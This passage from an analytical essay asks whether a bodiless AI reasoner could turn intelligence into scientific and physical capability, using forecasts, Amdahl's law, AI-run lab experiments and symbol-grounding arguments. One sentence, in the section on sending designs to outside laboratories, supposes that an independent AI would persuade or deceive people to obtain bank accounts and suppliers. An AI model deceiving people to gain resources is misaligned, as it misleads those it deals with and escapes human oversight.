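The argument often treats intelligence as a single substance that can be turned into any skill. Kelly disputes this in a 2017 essay. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do.

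*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that a machine's excellent performance on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, can't justify assuming it has broad abilities outside that task. This also counts against sceptics, because an AI that fails at something obvious may still be outstanding in general.

In MIT Technology Review's *The seven deadly sins of AI predictions* (2017), Brooks noted that a person who can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of the time could not. Current models answer such questions easily, but they are a different kind of system with far more training. Brooks was still right in 2017 to warn against inferring that a program that could label the photograph could also answer those questions.

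MIRI replies that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, whatever people call the difference. That is a good reason to think some minds have a very broad practical advantage over others, but it doesn't establish that a machine with one impressive ability, such as proving theorems, has that kind of advantage.

The argument would need a stronger connection, which computer scientists call "AI-completeness." A problem is AI-complete if solving it would amount to solving every other AI problem. The formal definition, borrowed from the theory of computation, requires that people can solve the problem and that a reasonably fast procedure can convert any other AI problem into it. One proposed candidate was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation. If conversation were AI-complete, a machine that mastered it could solve the other problems with little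 extra work.

In the theory of computation, mathematicians prove that a procedure exists for converting one problem into another. But nobody has given a procedure that converts loading a dishwasher into holding a conversation, and language models became fluent in conversation without becoming able to load dishwashers.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two former forecasters at the research group Epoch AI, have argued from history that an AI can have some impressive abilities without gaining others. They spoke in 2025 to Patel, a podcast host who had invested in their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. Besiroglu said someone could have called AlphaZero, the self-taught Go program, a "mini AGI" that only needed some text and context to become useful, but adding those wouldn't have worked. Erdil added that people did try the approach on mathematics and other fields, without getting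 competent systems.

Patel objected that language models are a better foundation. Turning a model trained on Internet text into a useful chatbot took about one per cent more computing, and teaching it to reason also took only a small fraction of the total. Besiroglu replied that this looks easy only in retrospect. In 2015, the same step would have required tens of thousands of chips and trillions of words of data that nobody had assembled. By his count, major new abilities had arrived about every three years, during a decade in which training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude. He expected room for only three or four more orders of magnitude.

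That trend rests on about three points (games, language, and reasoning with code), so it can't support a precise forecast. Erdil's own record is another reason for caution. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, he and Barnett reviewed predictions from 2023, and Erdil said he had been too pessimistic about mathematics and AI companies' revenue. People have repeatedly mistaken one ability for nearly all of them, but the next ability has often come sooner than sceptics expected.

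### An argument that no result can contradict

Brooks also objects to treating future AI as magic. He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton understood optics, but he would have no idea how the phone worked, and so no idea of its limits. He might suppose that it would glow forever without recharging, or wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people are in the same position with very advanced AI. When he doubts what it could do, they tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, which he says "is not an argument."

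MIRI uses a similar example to argue the opposite. Someone in 1517 who was shown the design of an air conditioner couldn't have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature relates to its pressure. A more capable mind may therefore have solutions that people couldn't recognise even if they saw them.

Both examples are sound, and together they show that ignorance leads people both to underestimate and to overestimate what is possible. Newton would have failed to predict the films and the music, and he might have expected the gold. *Think Twice* argues from the same ignorance that a lesser intelligence can't set definite limits, apart from the laws of physics, on what a greater one could do. It also admits that we can't be confident of success either, though people who repeat the first point tend to leave this out.

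If a machine that reasons brilliantly fails to learn to control a robot, a defender can say that it wasn't really superintelligent. The reader who commented on Inference Magazine's article came close to saying this in advance. But if having that skill is part of what "superintelligent" means, the claim that a superintelligence will have it is true by definition and gives no information about any machine somebody might actually build.

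Critics can also make predictions that are hard to disprove. Kelly ends his 2008 essay by predicting that the Singularity, the moment of runaway technological progress, will always seem near and never arrive, until people look back and realise that it has already happened.

### Where the hard part of the forecast goes

A forecast can estimate carefully when machines will reason well but cover everything after that in a single sentence. Readers then focus on the estimate, even if most of the uncertainty is about the later steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives general reasoning an 80 per cent chance of arriving by some date, and that the remaining skills then have a 30 per cent chance of following within three years. The chance of both is 24 per cent. A forecaster who reports 80 per cent without examining the second step is in effect treating that step as certain.

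A reader exchange at Second Thoughts concerns the claim that once AI can handle most knowledge work, highly capable robots will follow "within a few years at most". A defender of the claim argues that such an AI would speed up the development of robot software and perhaps hardware, and that the prospect of success would attract heavy investment, but admits that "this is all handwaving". Another comment notes that more than a quarter of American GDP comes from industries that depend heavily on physical labour, so it matters a good deal whether the claim is true.

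Patel and Erdil had a smaller version of the same dispute over a video game. Claude, Anthropic's language model, could explain how to get through a cave called Mount Moon in *Pokémon Red*, because the Internet is full of guides to it. When it played the game, it got stuck there for 48 hours. Patel said it only had to connect its explicit knowledge to its actions. Erdil asked, "is that easy?" AI systems have since become much better at unfamiliar games, so Patel's optimism about this particular gap looks justified. But Erdil was right to ask, because closing the gap took further development work.

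Besiroglu thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion obscures the hard part. He compares it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power did increase dramatically, but agriculture, transport, law and finance also changed, and people moved from the countryside to cities. In his view, a shortage of good reasoning isn't what holds back the world economy today, and better reasoners would need new supply chains and complementary inventions before they could speed it up much. Erdil compares good reasoning without such complements to a brilliant general with only a hundred soldiers. He told Barnett much the same about mathematics, calling it one input to a process with probably hundreds of bottlenecks.

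Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, reaches a similar position: asking whether intelligence can explode comes down to asking whether the economy can.

This is an objection to premise 2, that only knowledge and skill are missing. The comparison with horsepower is imperfect, because a machine that reasons well could help design whatever else the economy lacks, whereas a steam engine couldn't design a railway. People or robots would still have to build it. Besiroglu and Erdil still expect explosive economic growth eventually, driven by automation across the whole economy, and Erdil guessed that a system able to do every remote job would arrive around 2045.

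### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The best defence against the demand for a mechanism is an analogy with chess. A person can be almost certain that a strong chess engine will beat an amateur without predicting any of its moves. Anyone who could predict them all would play as well as the engine. Likewise, it may be unreasonable to ask exactly how a superintelligence would cure a disease before believing that it will.

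We can safely predict that a world chess champion will beat a club player without knowing the champion's moves, because Elo ratings summarise a long record of games of exactly the same kind. A player rated *A* who meets a player rated *B* has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. Erdil and Barnett put an average club player at about 1200 and a world champion at about 2800. The difference of 1,600 points gives the club player an expected score of about one in 10,000.

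The starting position matters too. The bet assumes that both players start with the usual pieces. An engine with only its king can't checkmate anyone, however well it plays, so ratings predict the winner only when a win is possible from the starting position.

How well curing a disease meets these conditions depends heavily on the disease. For example, chemists have found many antibiotics, so a new one that works against a familiar bacterium very probably exists, and standard tests can show whether a compound works. An AI system could build a track record on this task, and after enough successes people could reasonably trust it with the next bacterium without asking how it would proceed.

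No person or machine has halted human ageing, so there is no record to consult. A treatment may well be physically possible, but that doesn't show that a machine could find it with the data and instruments available now. In the strict sense of reasoning alone, the machine has to find the treatment from existing evidence, while in the loose sense it can order new experiments but has to wait for the results.

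MIRI might reply that Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero had no track record either before they played, and that each surpassed the skill humans had accumulated at its game. That is true, and a good reason not to treat a missing track record as evidence of failure. But people already knew that chess and Go could be won, what the legal moves were, and how to tell who had won.

### What would make the argument respectable

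A respectable version of the argument would first name what AI lacks, which is hard to do. The essay *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* suggests that AI in 2025 lacked memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but concedes that all of these are debatable and that the honest answer is "I dunno what's missing". If nobody can say what is missing, it is premature to claim either that a reasoner will supply it or that a reasoner can't.

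The next parts of the claim are a way to close the gap, a deadline, and a result that would count as failure. Suppose somebody claims that an AI system can learn to predict which new drugs will damage the liver. The gap is a lack of measurements on certain kinds of compound. To close it, the system would choose a few thousand compounds, have a laboratory test them on liver cells, and train on the results. The claimant allows a year. The claim fails if, by then, the system is no better than existing methods at predicting liver damage from compounds that were not in its training data.

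A claim like this can be useful even if it is wrong, because the way it fails can show which part was mistaken. The proposed route would be wrong if the cells behaved differently from a whole liver, but only the timetable would be wrong if the tests took three years. Anyone making the claim would also have to define in advance what counts as a system that "reasons in general", using tests that have nothing to do with livers. Otherwise, they could always explain failed predictions by saying that the system hadn't been intelligent enough.

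## The case that a system without a body can borrow hands and instruments

The system can test the claim about liver damage without a robot by sending its list of compounds to people in a laboratory and reading their results as a table of numbers. Those who hold the intermediate view think much of science could work this way. They agree with Kelly that experiments are necessary, but see no reason why whoever plans an experiment must also carry it out.

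The fullest statement of this view is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei imagines a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can do anything a person can do remotely, including ordering materials, giving people directions and operating laboratory equipment through a computer. The essay's sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dates to January 2026, repeats this definition as the starting point for a discussion of AI's risks.

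Amodei compares an AI system in biology to a principal investigator, the senior scientist who tells graduate students which experiments to run. A system that directs a laboratory can produce more and better data, and he offers the comparison in reply to biologists who say that AI can only analyse data.

The comparison between a language model and a principal investigator is a good one, except that most principal investigators spent years at the bench before directing others, so they know how a careless student can ruin a result. A language model would have to learn this from written accounts, from the data it gets back, or from the people doing the work.

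### What more intelligence can't speed up

Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force with too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence helps only where a shortage of intelligence is the problem. He calls the benefit of a little more of it the "marginal returns to intelligence", and lists five things that may limit that benefit:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
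- Data may be missing. Amodei's example, like Kelly's, is particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

The lack of a body is not among the five obstacles on Amodei's list. A human scientist of the same intelligence would face all five, and giving the machine arms would remove none of them. The list is therefore an objection to premise 2, that only knowledge and skill are missing, and to the speed that premise 4 assumes.

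He thinks these limits would severely hold back an intelligent system at first, but that it would find ways around most of them over time. It might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator.

He estimates that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He bases this on a rough count that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. One reason is that the same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Another is that many could have been made years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s,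 but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

These reasons support high returns to intelligence, but less strongly than Amodei suggests. Scientists who have made one big discovery also get more money, better equipment and stronger students, which help them make the next. And researchers spent some of the 25 years before gene editing on experiments to find out what CRISPR did in bacteria, and a cleverer reader of the 1980s papers would still have needed those results.

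### The arithmetic of waiting

Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip, in which a faster vehicle shortens the ride but not the choosing of groceries, has a general form. Suppose that physical work takes up a share *w* of a project's time and thinking takes up the rest. If thinking becomes *k* times faster and the physical work stays the same, the project takes *w* + (1 − *w*)/*k* of its former time. The speed-up is therefore

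1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can be only partly accelerated.

A one-year project that spends a fifth of its time in the laboratory has *w* = 0.2. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, nearly ten months of thought shrink to about three days, but the two and a half months of laboratory work remain, so the project goes about 4.8 times faster. The marginal returns to intelligence then fall, since thinking 1,000 times faster would raise the speedup only to 4.98, and no speed of thought could take it past five.

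A system that already thinks 100 times faster than people would gain far more from choosing experiments better, so that it can skip some tests, than from thinking faster still. If better choices cut the physical time to a quarter, the same project with *k* = 100 goes about 17 times faster, and the ceiling rises from 5 to 20. In a project that is nine-tenths physical work, though, thinking 100 times faster saves only about a tenth of the time. Even with the physical work cut to a quarter, that project would go only 4.4 times faster.

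The formula also gives a simple check on forecasts. A project can go ten times faster only if its remaining physical work fits into a tenth of the time the whole project takes today, however fast the system reasons. That may be realistic for designing a protein, but it would be difficult for a treatment that has to be shown to work in patients.

Amodei's tenfold estimate is about a whole field, though, and a field can also run more projects at once. Twenty trials of possible treatments, each lasting five years, would take a century one after another but five years side by side, provided there are enough patients, doctors and money. No single trial gets shorter, as with the thirty-year test of a lifespan drug, and if a second trial depends on the first one's results, the two take ten years.

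This explains two guesses in Amodei's essay that look inconsistent. He is open to 1,000 years of biological progress happening in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress happening in one, though both would require progress at least 100 times faster than today's. Several long experiments can be run one after another in ten years, but not in one.

Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of its size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. The Covid vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. A smaller trial is cheaper and recruits its patients sooner. But measuring five-year survival still takes five years, so he too hopes for reliable early signs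 that a treatment for ageing works.

### A language model in charge of an automated laboratory

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory owned by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to lower the cost of making a standard test protein using material extracted from cells instead of living cells. The ingredients can be mixed in a huge number of ways, and the best mixture is hard to predict.

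GPT-5 proposed batches of recipes, and a program rejected any that the laboratory couldn't carry out. Robots mixed the rest and measured how much protein each recipe made. The model then received the measurements, wrote notes interpreting them, and designed the next batch. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different recipes. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the best published result of $698. It also yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre.

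Although the system was described as autonomous, people prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote the programs that controlled them. When the model's notes from the first round showed that identical mixtures were giving very different yields, staff had to test some of the ingredients by hand and change how they prepared them. They also bought substances that the model had requested.

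The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, but it is hard to know how much of it to credit to GPT-5. Before that round, the team had improved two of the main biological ingredients and given the model Internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. GPT-5 deserves some credit, because it had suggested several of the substances used to set that record before it saw the paper. But Smith and colleagues compare their result with a published one, not with what human scientists or an ordinary optimisation program could have done with the same robots.

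The team also tried to pick out good designs before testing them by having another language model, playing a senior scientist, grade each proposal in the first three rounds. The best recipes came from proposals some with high grades and some with low ones, and costs kept falling in two later rounds in which the team didn't use grades. This suggests, though not conclusively, that much of the progress came from testing thousands of mixtures rather than from knowing in advance which would work.

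The timetable is more encouraging for those who expect fast progress, because the physical part of a project includes plenty of delay unrelated to the speed of chemistry. A reaction usually took about 20 hours, so six rounds with a single wait each would have required five days of waiting. The project took six months. Robots can't run every test at once, but much of the time must have gone on preparation, purchases, repairs and queues, all of which better organisation can shorten. The last three rounds took only two months.

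The result is fairly narrow. When the team used one of its best recipes to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared in a standard test, though a more sensitive test detected nine. The task also suited the method unusually well because every experiment was small and gave a clear number within about a day. In *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI argued that the bottleneck in much of the life sciences is the need for repeated rounds of testing. Automated laboratories can remove that bottleneck when a round takes a day, but not when it takes five years.

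### Sending designs to somebody else's laboratory

A system may not need to control a laboratory if it can send its designs to a company that makes and tests them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports one such case. Two Claude models designed small proteins meant to attach to 15 target molecules. Many drugs work by attaching to a target in this way. People supplied a long initial prompt and did little after that.

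More than 20 per cent of Claude's protein binder designs worked, and Anthropic gives 10 to 15 per cent as typical for the field, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*. The success rate varied widely by target, from as many as 90 per cent for some to zero for at least one. Researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively, which makes the results easier to compare but probably made the task easier too.

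Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, produced and tested the proteins. The Next Web notes that production and testing still take weeks, while designing a new protein used to take specialists months for each target. The thinking was the slow part in this case, so speeding it up saved a lot of time. Adaptyv Bio argues that AI will have to learn from automated laboratories as well as fixed datasets. The company sells laboratory tests, so it would benefit if that were true, but every design failed for some targets, which supports its argument.

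The campaign also gives a fair idea of how a bodiless system could hire labour. Instructions go as text to a firm that already has the staff and machines. The system would still lack a bank account, legal standing and a firm willing to take its orders, all of which Anthropic had. A system working for a company can use the company's, whereas one acting on its own would have to persuade or deceive somebody to get them, and its suppliers could refuse to continue.

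### The enzyme claim

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its own biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of the model searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 to examine more closely. In viruses that infect bacteria, one copy found a series of short repeats beside two genes, an arrangement resembling CRISPR.

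According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, but Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and a second, unknown protein as parts of a larger system. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched its work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In The Insider's Russian-language summary, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre said he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the related RNA molecules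 more than a year before the announcement. The group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic said its AI had located by itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes to Claude, and he worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Both accounts could be true. Two groups studying the same data may well notice the same pattern, and a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system. Outsiders can't rule out the other explanation without seeing Claude's training data.

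If Anthropic is right, the episode is decent evidence that published data contain discoveries their readers have missed, and that a machine can find some of them quickly. Anthropic estimates that the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. If Mestre's drafts did reach the model, the episode is much weaker evidence, because people had already done the hard part. In either case, the clue came from an experiment someone had done years earlier.

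The episode is weaker evidence that a model can borrow hands, because human scientists did all the laboratory work. Their early experiments suggest that the system might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic published them. The search took less than a day, but finding out what the system does and whether it is useful in medicine will take much longer, and Amodei's hopes for gene therapy depend on that work.

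### Whether instructions work in untrained hands

Ginkgo's staff and Anthropic's biologists already knew how to work in a laboratory. A system employing far more people would soon run out of specialists, so it matters whether a language model can guide beginners.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the Internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the Internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five biological tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no technical instruction. The people who judged their work didn't know which group had produced it.

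Four people in the language-model group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure, against five in the Internet group (6.6 per cent). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent and 12 per cent. One more success would have made the two groups practically equal, so the trial gives no reason to think that the models did harm. It can't rule out a sizeable benefit either, because with so few people finishing, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

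Other measures favoured the models slightly. In the language-model group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, against 55.3 per cent of the Internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The language-model group also got further through the steps of most tasks. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that access to a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

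The results only partly support the conclusion that written advice can't teach manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows what careful handling looks like. But more than half of the people without a model learned to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. On another task, the models often gave wrong information about which materials to use, an error that manual skill couldn't have corrected.

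The trial also relied on the beginners to decide what to ask and to recognise bad answers. Forty per cent of those with a model never sent it a photograph, so it was often advising on work it couldn't see. Amodei instead envisages a system that directs the work and receives the results. Newer models may also give better advice, so the trial is a poor guide to what a current system could do with a trained technician and a camera.

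The study is a better guide to how quickly the supply of people who can do laboratory work could grow. About 94 per cent of the participants failed to complete the core tasks after roughly 150 hours in a laboratory that others had built and stocked. If later models don't greatly improve that result, a system that needs ten times as many experiments will have to compete for existing technicians, wait for new ones to train, or pay for more automated laboratories, which people will have to build first.

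## Whether words alone can carry knowledge of things

A system that runs a laboratory by sending instructions has to know what its instructions are about. If it has learned the word "flask" only from text, it may not know what a flask is when it tells a technician to warm one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers thought that a model could come to understand language in a non-trivial way from text alone. Part of the disagreement is over the word "understand", which may mean that the model's words refer to real flasks, or only that its instructions about flasks work.

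### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads her to more Chinese characters, so she could keep looking them up forever without learning what any of them stands for.

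Harnad thinks learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language and impossible for someone with no first language. Codebreakers do something similar to the difficult version when they decipher ancient scripts using word frequencies and guesses about what the writers probably discussed, but they rely on a first language and a lifetime of experience. A text-only model is closer to the person with no first language, whom Harnad says in a footnote even access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches the problem in much the same form and treats text as ungrounded, like other symbols.

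Harnad's own solution was to connect some words to the senses. Suppose a system has learned from sensory input to pick out horses and stripes. The description "a horse with stripes" would then let it recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Most words could get their meaning from other words, as long as the chain of definitions ends in words with a sensory connection. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how large that starting vocabulary has to be. If it can be quite small, a text-trained system may need only a modest amount of sensory training to connect the rest of what it has read to the senses.

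Harnad aimed his argument at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He thought neural networks might be part of the solution, because they could learn which features of an image distinguish a horse from a mule. A large language model is a neural network that converts each piece of text into a vector, or list of numbers, and calculates with the vectors. But a text-only model learns its vector for "horse" only from text, so switching from symbols to vectors doesn't solve Harnad's puzzle. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière named this new version of the puzzle in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023).

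In 1980 the philosopher John Searle made a more sweeping argument. He imagined himself in a room, answering notes in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. People outside would think he was fluent, but he wouldn't understand any Chinese. He concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that, on this view, adding cameras and microphones doesn't help, because they supply "just more Chinese", meaning more symbols to process by rule.

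Searle's argument therefore applies equally to a text-only model and to a robot that can see the flask, pick it up and warm it. Whatever it proves about understanding, it gives no reason to expect the text-only model to accomplish less. Harnad's argument might give one, because he thinks senses would make a difference. Yet he says in another footnote that, strictly speaking, grounding is a problem for people who want to explain the mind. If ungrounded symbols produced all the performance AI researchers wanted, he says, the researchers would have no reason to require grounding. He does suspect that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

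### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the puzzle for language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, an octopus on the sea floor taps a cable that carries messages between two people on land. It has never seen land, but it becomes so good at predicting the messages that it can use the words as the two people do. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) describes a test that the octopus would fail. If it had to pick out a coconut from several objects, knowing how "coconut" combines with other words would not help.

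Bender and Koller make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the octopus can't learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. The cable carries only the expressions, so the octopus can't learn the relation. The second is that the octopus can't even imitate someone who understands, because the messages contain no information about how to interpret them. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, by Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), examines this second claim.

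The first claim depends heavily on the definition, and it could be true even of an octopus that conversed flawlessly for the rest of its life. The second is a prediction about performance, so experiments can provide evidence against it.

The coconut test doesn't settle the second claim, because it requires the octopus to do something other than converse. The octopus needs to know what a coconut looks like to point at one, but to explain how to keep a fire alight in the rain, it needs only what people have written about fires, rain and shelter. If the two speakers had discussed all of these, it could probably put together a decent answer. If they had never mentioned fire, it would probably fail, but so might a person who had grown up without fire. The failure would then come from a gap in the two speakers' messages, which contain far less text than a modern model is trained on.

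### What a perfect reader could learn from equalities

Bender and Koller also gave the example of a system that reads source code but never sees the results of running it. They doubted that it could learn what programs do. Critics replied that code often contains tests. After the line "x = 3", a programmer may write "assert x == 3", which halts the program if the two sides differ. Programmers write tests that they expect to pass, so such lines reveal something about what the code does.

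Merrill and colleagues turned this reply into a mathematical problem. Their learner can choose any two expressions and any surrounding text, ask whether the expressions have the same value there, and always get a correct answer. After a finite number of questions, the learner must write down a representation of each expression. A separate procedure must then decide from those representations, without asking any questions, whether two expressions are equal in a given context. The learner succeeds only if this procedure is right about every pair in every context.

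In some languages, an expression has the same value wherever it can legitimately appear. Merrill and colleagues call these languages *strongly transparent*. Simple addition is an example, since 2+6 is 8 in any larger sum. Here the learner can always succeed. It goes through all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and asks whether each one equals the expression *e*. It stops at the first "yes" and records the position:

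*μ*(*e*) = the smallest *i* for which *s*ᵢ has the same value as *e*

The search must end because *e* itself is on the list. If shorter strings come first, then 2+3, 1+4 and 5 all get the position of the string "5". Two expressions therefore get the same number exactly when they have the same value. But the learner has learned only which expressions are equal. Nothing connects its record of 5 with five eggs, so Harnad's problem remains even when the learner succeeds.

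The proof no longer holds when an expression's value can change with its context, as a variable's value does in code and the reference of "it" does in English. To show that failure is sometimes unavoidable, Merrill and colleagues describe a family of tiny programs. Each compares a visible number *n* with a hidden number *M* and prints whether *n* is smaller. *M* is fixed within each language, but it could be any whole number or infinity. The learner has to represent the comparison well enough to tell, for every *n*, whether it is true.

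The learner must eventually stop asking and write down its representations. Suppose that *M* is infinite and the largest *n* it asks about is 1,000. The comparison is true every time. The learner would have received the same answers if *M* were 1,001, so it would have written the same representations. But when *n* is 1,001, the comparison is true if *M* is infinite and false if *M* is 1,001. A procedure that works from those representations gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. If the learner asked about numbers up to a million, the same mistake would occur at a larger *n*.

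This impossibility proof depends on strict conditions. The programs must allow arbitrarily large numbers. If *n* can't exceed a million, the learner can learn all it needs about *M* with about twenty questions, by halving the range each time. A single mistake also counts as failure, so a learner that misjudged one comparison in a billion would do no better than one that guessed. Merrill and colleagues suggest relaxing this standard in future work.

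Ordinary text doesn't fit either theorem well. English isn't strongly transparent, so the guarantee of success doesn't apply. Readers also can't find an answer to every question in a library, and some of what they read is false. On the other hand, text contains much more than equalities. A programmer who uses a constant normally states its value somewhere, which the programs in the proof never do. Merrill and colleagues expect English to be harder than code because the meaning of a phrase such as "the dog" depends on the situation as well as the surrounding words. However, they acknowledge that they "do not prove anything about natural languages".

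We can also learn little from the theorem about whether a body matters. A person who ran the tiny programs and watched the screen would be stuck too, since no finite number of runs can show that *M* is infinite. The obstacle is having only finite evidence about an unlimited range of cases, and sight would remove it only if the person could see *M* itself.

### Meaning as a place among other ideas

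Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its *conceptual role*, the philosophers' term for its connections with other concepts. They reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to, since people can think about a perpetual motion machine or an aphid-sized accordion, although neither exists. People can also recognise unfamiliar kinds of postage stamp, such as one made of clear glass, one bigger than a house, or one that exists only as a computer record. Each is a stamp roughly because somebody pays for it so that a letter will be delivered, which connects the concept of a stamp to those of payment and delivery.

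If that is right, text is a promising source, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare recovering those concepts from text to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements. They also cite a mathematical result that a single measurement, recorded over time, can sometimes be enough to reconstruct the shape of a system that varies in several dimensions. Another of their examples is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It often leaves the right space for a zinc ion and arranges the surrounding parts of the protein correctly, although its training data did not include these ions.

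These examples show that a limited record can reveal a great deal about whatever produced it, but they also suggest that it can reveal only what affected it. AlphaFold could probably infer the zinc because the ion affects the shape of the protein around it, and the training data included those shapes. The Moon's path reveals the pull of gravity, but not the colour of the rocks on its surface. Similarly, a model can recover a fact about flasks only if that fact has influenced what somebody wrote. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including its appearance, but they don't accept that it therefore has none of the concept.

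Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that connections alone do not determine the meaning of even a word as simple as "and". "A and B" is true only when both parts are true, and an electronic AND gate follows the same pattern, giving an output of 1 only when both inputs are 1. But the 1 could stand for "true", "bright" or "high voltage". If 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true", the same gate computes "or", because the output is false only when both inputs are false.

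This seems right about meaning, but it matters less for capability. If a system's internal states could stand for either "and" or "or", and both interpretations always lead to the same output, the ambiguity can't cause a mistake. If the interpretations lead to different outputs in some case, testing that case could distinguish them. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a few examples linking words to the world were enough for language models to align their internal structure with the world's, which suggests that few such tests are needed.

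### Borrowing a word from other people

Another reply accepts that words must refer to things but denies that each speaker needs contact with those things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, contrast two cases. In the first, ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to spell out a sentence about the mathematician Peano, but the ants haven't said anything. In the second, a student called Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so his word must refer to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about the man fits Gödel better.

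According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the difference between them is history. Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Likewise, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches when she says "beech", partly because she relies on people who can tell. A language model is trained on words with histories of this kind. If the model counts as a member of the community, its words may refer to things it has never encountered. Mandelkern and Linzen see a similar use of history in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

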